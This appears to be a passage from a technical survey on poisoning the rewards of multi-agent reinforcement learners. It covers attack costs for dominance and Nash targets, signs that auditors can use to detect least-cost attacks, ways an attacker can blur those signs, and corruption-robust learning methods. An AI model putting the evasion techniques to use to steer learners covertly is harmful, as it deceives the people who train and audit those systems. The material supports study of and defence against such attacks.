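| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 11,264 | 1.1 |

The last column is calculated from the bound and doesn't appear in the paper. The cost grows exponentially with the number of agents, but so does the dataset, because dominance requires every joint action to appear in it. Dividing the cost by the n × A^n recorded rewards gives an average change of (2b + 2ρ + ι)/A per reward, which doesn't depend on the number of agents.

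With two actions, the formula gives the exact minimum for this dataset. With more actions, the minimum is higher because the attacker can raise the target action's reward only to b and then has to lower the reward of every alternative by 2ρ + ι. For ten actions and the same values of b, ρ and ι, closing each gap requires a total change of 2 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.8, compared with 2.2 for two actions.

One entry per joint action would be too few to give agents a ρ as small as 0.05. By the earlier formula for ρ, with a 5% error probability, two agents would need about 7,000 entries per joint action and ten agents about 15,900. The lower bounds would then be about 62,000 for two agents and 179 million for ten.

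An attacker may run out of data before the cost becomes a problem. With ten agents, reaching that ρ would take a dataset of about 16 million rounds. Twenty agents with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, so a million rounds can't cover them all even once.

### What a Nash target saves

The exponential growth comes from the A^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions against which a dominant action has to win. A strict Nash equilibrium involves only one of them, which is why it takes n(A − 1) inequalities instead of n(A − 1)A^(n−1), or 10 instead of 5,120 for ten agents with two actions. (An early version of Wu and colleagues' paper leaves out the factor n in the count for dominance.)

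In the worst-case dataset for ten agents, making the target a strict Nash equilibrium costs 10 × 2.2 = 22 instead of 11,264. The attacker needs data on only 11 of the 1,024 joint actions: the target and the ten in which exactly one agent deviates from it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this unilateral coverage.

Reducing the cost this way makes it uncertain what the agents will do. One of the lowest-cost attacks raises everyone's reward at the target from −1 to 1 and cuts the reward for deviating alone from 1 to 0.8. If anyone else deviates, an agent still gets −1 for complying and 1 for deviating. All ten agents deviating is therefore another strict equilibrium, which also gives each agent 1.

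Suppose each of the other nine agents complies independently with probability p. Complying earns an agent 0.2 more than deviating if all nine comply, and 2 less if any of them doesn't. It is the better choice only if

0.2 × p⁹ > 2 × (1 − p⁹),

which requires p to be about 99%. The belief in the others' compliance that McMahan and colleagues rely on therefore has to be very strong here.

Two-player zero-sum games avoid this loss of certainty, because strict means unique there, as Han and colleagues state.

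A compromise extends the 8-point redesign of the prisoner's dilemma. The designer puts the agents in order and makes the first agent's target action dominant. The second agent's target action only has to be its best action when the first agent complies, the third's only when the first two do, and so on. With ten agents and two actions each, this requires 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 inequalities. In the worst-case dataset, it costs about 2,251, a fifth of the cost of full dominance, and the target is still the only coarse correlated equilibrium. But the cost still grows exponentially, and the tenth agent may have to learn that the other nine comply before it has a reason to comply itself.

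### Paying only for what happens

The interior design of Ma and colleagues makes the target dominant too, but the bound on its cost grows only polynomially with the number of agents. If the cost is the sum of the changes to all agents' losses, the bound is of order n² × T^α.

Only one joint action occurs in each round, so the designer's cost counts changes to n losses instead of n × A^n. If each agent's regret stays the same, going from two agents to ten multiplies the bound by about 14, whereas the worst-case cost of poisoning a dataset rises by a factor of 1,280.

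The interior design also doesn't require writing out a huge table of losses. Without thresholding, the designer only has to commit to the formula in advance, and can then calculate each loss after seeing what the agents did.

When the target is some agent's worst outcome, the designer has to use the boundary design, whose cost has two parts. The cost of missed rounds is of order n² × T^(1−ε), while payments for compliance are of order n × T^(α+ε). Missed rounds therefore matter more in larger groups, which favours a higher ε. If we ignore constant factors, the two parts balance at

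ε = (1 − α)/2 + ln n / (2 ln T).

For ten EXP3.P agents and a million rounds, that is 0.33 instead of 0.25.

The same contrast appears for a one-time change to a known game, between McMahan and colleagues' offline cost and their online cost. The offline cost is the total change to the reward table, and the online cost weights changes by visits under the target policy. In the worst-case game with ten agents, a designer who knows the rewards (so ρ is 0) can lower the reward for every alternative to −1 and raise the reward for every target action to −0.9. The offline cost is then 10,752. When every agent complies, the online cost is only 0.1 per agent, or 1 per round.

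The online cost excludes what the designer pays while the agents are still learning. If the designer has to pay for every proposed change, the cost again grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Cheap and expensive games

If the target is already dominant by the required margin, the cost is zero however many agents there are. But the cost can be high even in a randomly generated game. Suppose ten agents have two actions each, and every average reward is an independent random number between −1 and 1. With ρ = 0.05, ι = 0.1 and one entry per joint action, the average gap is about 0.44. Making a given target dominant then costs about 2,270, or a fifth of the worst case.

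The volunteer's dilemma also has a high cost by this measure. An agent gains 1 by free-riding if at least one other agent volunteers. With ten agents, this happens in 511 of the 512 situations that each agent could face, and the gap in each of them is 1.1 with a margin of 0.1. Changing the whole table therefore costs 10 × 511 × 1.1 = 5,621. Making it a strict Nash equilibrium for everyone to volunteer would cost 10 × 1.1 = 11.

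Yet a government could state the larger redesign in one sentence, as a fine of 1.1 for anyone who doesn't volunteer when somebody else does. That single rule changes thousands of cells. If the designer's real difficulty is getting a rule accepted, the total change to the table greatly overstates it.

The cost also falls when each agent's reward depends on only a few others. If ten agents with two actions each stand in a circle and each is affected only by its two neighbours, an agent faces four situations instead of 512. The worst case then has 40 gaps, which would cost 88 to close if each situation appeared once in the data. With a fixed number of neighbours, the cost grows in proportion to the number of agents. When the rewards are changed in a dataset, this reduction depends on the agents knowing who affects them. If they estimate a separate reward for each of the 1,024 joint actions,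 as Wu and colleagues assume, the attacker still has to edit all the relevant entries.

### Large groups with simple structure

Interchangeable agents can make the designer's calculations easier. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator who pays players to move step by step from one equilibrium to a better one. One row player faces k column players, and each column player's payoff depends only on its own action and the row player's. In each round, the mediator pays players what they lose by not playing their best response to the previous round.

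The cheapest plan is the shortest path through a graph whose points are joint actions. With ten column players who have two actions each, the graph has 1,024 points for each action of the row player. But the column players all have the same payoffs, so only the number choosing each action matters, which reduces the 1,024 points to 11. If the number of actions per column player is fixed, the time needed to find the cheapest plan grows polynomially with the number of column players, k. If the number of actions can grow as well, even deciding whether the mediator can make the move for free is NP-complete.

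Other researchers limit the designer to a small set of adjustable numbers. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) studies agents who jointly influence a system with linear dynamics and have quadratic costs. The designer sets a simple incentive formula for each agent at each step. With four state variables and one control variable per agent, each formula has six parameters. Ten steps therefore require 600 parameters for ten agents and 6,000 for a hundred. The designer aims to keep the system close to a social target without too much control effort, which is a narrower goal than installing an arbitrary joint policy.

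In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025), a designer also adjusts shared parameters that affect rewards and transitions, with the goal of improving an overall result such as revenue or congestion. Finding the best parameters exactly would require computing Nash equilibria among many agents, which is intractable, so the paper approximates the group with a mean-field game.

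In the mean-field games of Widmer and colleagues, the designer needs to set one payment for each state and action, whether there are a hundred agents or a million. The total payment still grows with the number of agents. In the example with two routes, the designer also can't choose which driver takes which route.

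## Detecting and withstanding reward changes

A person judging a reward log rarely has an untouched copy to compare it with. The attack programs still offer some help, because an attacker who minimises the total change leaves a recognisable pattern. The signs described here are inferred from those programs, mostly from the dominance attack by Wu and colleagues, who don't test whether the signs could be used to detect an attacker.

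### Signs of a least-cost attack

The clearest sign of an attack is that many of the target action's leads over the best alternative equal the same minimum value. Suppose the agents average the recorded rewards and the attacker wants the target action to be dominant by ι. Where the target action already leads by more than ι, the attacker has no reason to change the rewards. Elsewhere, the attacker changes them until the lead is exactly ι, to avoid changing them more than necessary.

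The earlier game, with ten agents, two actions each and random rewards between −1 and 1, has 5,120 leads. The attacker needs each lead to be at least 0.2 after allowing for uncertainty. In untouched data, about 60% of the leads would be below 0.2. After an attack that changes the rewards as little as possible, those roughly 3,000 leads would all equal 0.2.

If the number of entries varies, the leads of careful agents' target actions won't all be the same, because the attacker has to add the half-widths of two confidence intervals to the margin. With the usual half-widths, the changed leads in a one-shot game follow a formula:

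lead = ι + c × (1/√N₁ + 1/√N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of entries for the two joint actions and c is a constant. An auditor who doesn't know ι or c can plot the leads against the term in brackets. After a least-cost attack, many points will lie on a straight line, with none below it.

The edits should also be concentrated in certain joint actions. In a one-shot game, an attacker who wants a strict Nash equilibrium has no reason to change the rewards for joint actions in which two or more agents deviate from the target. With two players and ten actions each, 81 of the 100 cells stay unchanged. Among the other 19, the edits should fall mostly on joint actions with few entries.

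An auditor who can still play the real game should therefore test a few of those cells. Suppose a log shows an average reward of 2 for defecting on a cooperator, and the auditor suspects that the true average is 5. If rewards have no noise, one new round is enough to tell the two averages apart. If rewards are noisy but stay between −5 and 5, 67 new rounds are enough to keep the chance of error to at most 5%, whichever average is true.

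Values at the payoff bounds are weaker evidence. To lower the average of ten recorded 5s to 2, an attacker can change all ten to 2 or change three to the lower bound of −5. Both options change the rewards by a total of 30. Some linear programming solvers tend to return the second kind of solution, but an attacker can easily choose the first. An attacker can also use only values that normally occur in the game.

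Live rewards may show a different pattern. Under Ma and colleagues' interior design without thresholding, an agent's loss depends only on whether it plays its target action and how many others play theirs. If a farmer can graze 0 to 15 sheep, the 15 non-target choices would all give the same loss as each other, for any given choices by the other farmers.

None of these signs is hard to hide. In the ten-agent game, the attacker could blur the pile-up by adding a random amount between 0 and 0.1 to each of the 3,000 changed leads, which would raise the total change by only about 7%. Unaltered data can also look suspicious. Many leads will be exactly 1 if a game's rewards are whole numbers. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma also has a dominant action.

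### Learning from partly false records

Agents could instead use a learning method that tolerates some false records. In 2023, Wu and colleagues knew of no such defence for several agents learning from a dataset. Wu's thesis has "defense" in its title, but its four main chapters are all about ways to change rewards.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, consider an attacker who reads the whole dataset and replaces a share ε of its entries with any values, including false states and actions. Wu and colleagues' attacker can change the rewards in every entry but nothing else. Nika and colleagues measure the damage by the gap, the total the two players could gain by deviating from the policies they learned. The gap is 0 in a Nash equilibrium.

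They study games in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. If the game has no such structure, d is the number of combinations of state and joint action. For every algorithm, there is a game with H steps and a corrupted dataset on which the gap is at least of order

H × d × ε

with probability at least 1/4. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error if the attacker can corrupt the same share of it.

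The proposed algorithms follow Cui and Du's two-game method, but estimate Q values with a form of regression that tolerates outliers. Where needed, they use a penalty that also allows for corruption. The resulting guarantees depend on coverage:

| What the data cover | What the attacker can replace | Gap due to corruption, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, even after the attack | Anything | H²dε |
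| The equilibrium and all deviations by one player, even after the attack | Rewards and next states | H²dε |
| The same, but only before the attack | Anything | H²d^(3/2)√ε |

The third case is worse because the attacker can overwrite the entries that the agents need. Nika and colleagues reduce the bound for this case to order H²d³ε under a further condition on the features.

These bounds can be too large to be useful. For example, in a ten-step game with three states and two actions per player, d is 12, and the gap can't exceed 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, 1% corruption gives a lower bound of 1.2 and an upper bound of 12 in the first two cases. The third bound falls below 10 only if the attacker has corrupted fewer than about 6 entries in a million.

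The table also assumes that coverage is fairly even. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, but in only 20 of them did one player choose Rock and the other Paper, with each player choosing Rock in ten. An attacker who reverses those 20 results corrupts only 2% of the data, but makes both players choosing Rock the only equilibrium. No estimator could recover the true results, because the dataset no longer has any genuine record of Rock against Paper.

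If coverage isn't uniform, the agents' learning algorithm also needs the value of ε. Nika and colleagues show that any algorithm that learns well from clean data but isn't given ε can end up with a gap of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4, however small ε is. One explanation is that a few entries may contain all the information about an important action, and an algorithm that would rely on them when they are genuine will also rely on them when they are false.

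If a user allows for 5% corruption, the penalty is large enough for that much corruption even when every entry is genuine, so the agents may avoid good actions that the data cover poorly. If the user sets ε to 0, the method for the second case matches the best earlier guarantee for clean data. No penalty is needed with uniform coverage, but few real logs have it.

### What a small gap leaves open

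A small gap limits what the agents could gain by changing their behaviour, but it does not always rule out the attacker's target. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose Rock have a gap of 2, since each could gain 1 by switching to Paper. A guarantee that the gap is below 2 rules this out. But a guarantee that it is at most 0.2 still allows both players to choose Rock 40% of the time and the other signs 30% each.

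If the target is already an equilibrium of the true game, its gap is 0, so even a perfect guarantee allows it. This does limited harm in a zero-sum game, because a small gap also keeps both players' payoffs close to the game's value. A small gap doesn't limit the harm this way in general-sum games. In the stag hunt, for example, an attacker might want both agents to gather, which has a gap of 0 but gives each agent 2 instead of 5.

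An auditor who suspects a particular target should therefore use trusted data to estimate that target's gap in the real game. The guarantee must be smaller than this gap to rule out the target.

### More agents and preference data

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the guarantees to general-sum games with any number of agents. Each record contains two trajectories, or sequences of states and joint actions, and a label for each agent showing which trajectory it prefers. An agent prefers the first with probability

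1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

where D is how much more total reward the first trajectory gives it. The attacker can replace a share ε of these records, including the trajectories.

The method first estimates each agent's rewards with a trimmed fit, which leaves out the records that fit worst. It then estimates the gap of every joint policy, using optimistic values for deviations and pessimistic values for compliance, and picks the policy with the smallest estimated gap. The part of the gap due to corruption grows roughly as nε if the data cover all directions in the feature space, but as n√ε if they cover only an equilibrium and deviations by one agent. Nobody has yet shown whether the √ε dependence is unavoidable under the weaker coverage.

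The theorem for full coverage includes a factor that grows as e^H, which is about 22,000 for a ten-step game. The paper's summary table omits this factor, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. Even when the data are clean, the trimming can discard genuine but unusual preferences.

Searching through every joint policy is impractical, so a third version uses a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. It runs Optimistic Hedge, a no-regret algorithm, in each stage game. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the dataset size and the number of features, and the n√ε rate stays the same. For a pure target, the gap is the same under both equilibrium concepts, so switching to the weaker one makes no difference. The weaker concept does admit more kinds of random behaviour, including the coarse correlated equilibria that consist entirely of dominated actions.

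### Corrupted rewards during play

Agents who learn as they play can also adapt to false feedback. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) studies agents who are told after each round what each action would have earned on average against the others' strategies. The amount of corruption, C, is the largest error in each round's figures, summed over all rounds. The paper's algorithm takes smaller steps when the figures have fluctuated a lot, so it doesn't need the value of C in advance.

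In a two-player zero-sum game where only the feedback is false, an agent's regret in true payoffs grows at most in proportion to C, apart from smaller terms. If both players' totals grow more slowly than T, their average play still approaches a Nash equilibrium of the true game. With clean feedback, regret doesn't grow with T, and the bound is slightly better than the best earlier one, so the defence does almost no harm when it isn't needed. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* also covers corrupted payoffs in two-player zero-sum games.

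The result is consistent with that of Ma and colleagues, whose designer can install a target at a total cost that grows more slowly than T, because C includes false information about actions the agents didn't take and that cost doesn't. After the 10-point redesign, a prisoner facing a cooperator learns that defecting would have earned 2 instead of 5. In a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, the designer pays nothing, but C rises by 3,000 for each prisoner, which is too much error for the guarantee to protect them.

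If the agents really receive the changed rewards, as they would under a tax, it makes more sense to measure regret against those rewards. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games this regret grows only as the square root of the corruption, and that no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate. But an agent with low regret by this measure has learned to do what the designer wants.

### Planning for the worst rewards

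Agents can also plan for the possibility that the recorded rewards are wrong. In a robust Markov game, each agent has an estimate of the game and a set of possible errors, and it maximises its expected reward under the errors that are worst for it. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove that when only the rewards are uncertain, the robust game is equivalent to the estimated game with a penalty that depends on the agents' strategies.

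The penalty depends on the shape of the set of possible errors. If every reward could be wrong by up to ρ, the worst case lowers an agent's expected reward by ρ whatever it does. Because this penalty is constant, planning for these errors doesn't change the equilibrium.

Suppose the prisoners learn from a dataset poisoned to match the 10-point redesign, and allow for errors of up to 3 in every reward. The true game is among the possibilities they consider, yet cooperation is still dominant, so the attacker still gets its target. When both cooperate, the most each can guarantee is 3 − 3 = 0. Each actually gets 3, so the guarantee holds.

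Another set of errors does change their behaviour. Suppose that, for each action by the other prisoner, the squared errors in an agent's rewards add up to at most α². If the agent cooperates with probability p, the penalty is

α × √(p² + (1 − p)²),

which is largest when the agent always chooses the same action. With α = 3, the true game is again among the possibilities. Each prisoner now cooperates only about 62% of the time, although cooperation leads by 1 in the data. The cost of this caution is easy to see when the data are clean. An agent with an action that really is better by 1 will choose an inferior one 38% of the time, losing 0.38 per round on average.

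Finding a robust equilibrium can be difficult even in a one-shot zero-sum game. Let r be the estimated payoff to the row player and w the half-width of its confidence interval. The row player plans for its worst case, r − w, and the column player for its own, −r − w. These sum to −2w, which varies between joint actions, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Any two-player general-sum game can take this form after subtracting a constant from the payoffs. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, for which no efficient method is known.

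The problem becomes tractable if the penalty splits into two parts, one that depends only on the row player's strategy and one that depends only on the column player's. Each player can ignore the part it doesn't control, which leaves a zero-sum game with a separate penalty for each player. McMahan and colleagues show how to solve such games in polynomial time, working backward through the steps of a Markov game. Both sets of errors in the prisoners' example allow this split.

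Nika and colleagues avoid the difficulty by solving a separate zero-sum game for each player. These games are easy to solve, but the two resulting strategies need not be best responses to each other.

### Games that resist cheap attacks

Some learners are hard to steer even without a special defence. Suppose a seller chooses among three equally spaced prices and assumes that its reward changes linearly with price. An attacker can make the lowest or highest price look best, but never the middle one, because the seller's estimated reward for the middle price is always halfway between its estimates for the other two.

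The test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues identifies such cases exactly for a single learner in a linear environment. Even when the test rules out low-budget attacks, one with a large enough budget might still succeed.

They checked the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, with up to 20,000 episodes in each environment. Where the test predicted success, the learner adopted the attacker's goal in 97% to 100% of environments, depending on the task. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93%. The approximations varied between runs, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. An auditor therefore has to test the representation that the learner uses.

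The test is also less conclusive when the attacker has to estimate the environment, because finding no attack then shows only that the particular method failed with the available data.

This exact test covers only one learner. For several learners in Markov games, Liu and Lai give conditions under which attacks succeed and examples in which they fail, but no test that fully separates vulnerable games from robust ones. A natural extension would be to keep the target's rewards fixed and find the largest lead that every agent's target action could have while the others complied. If no positive lead were possible, the attacker couldn't make the target a strict Nash equilibrium without changing the rewards of agents who comply. A positive lead wouldn't prove that the game was vulnerable, because the learners might still settle on another equilibrium.
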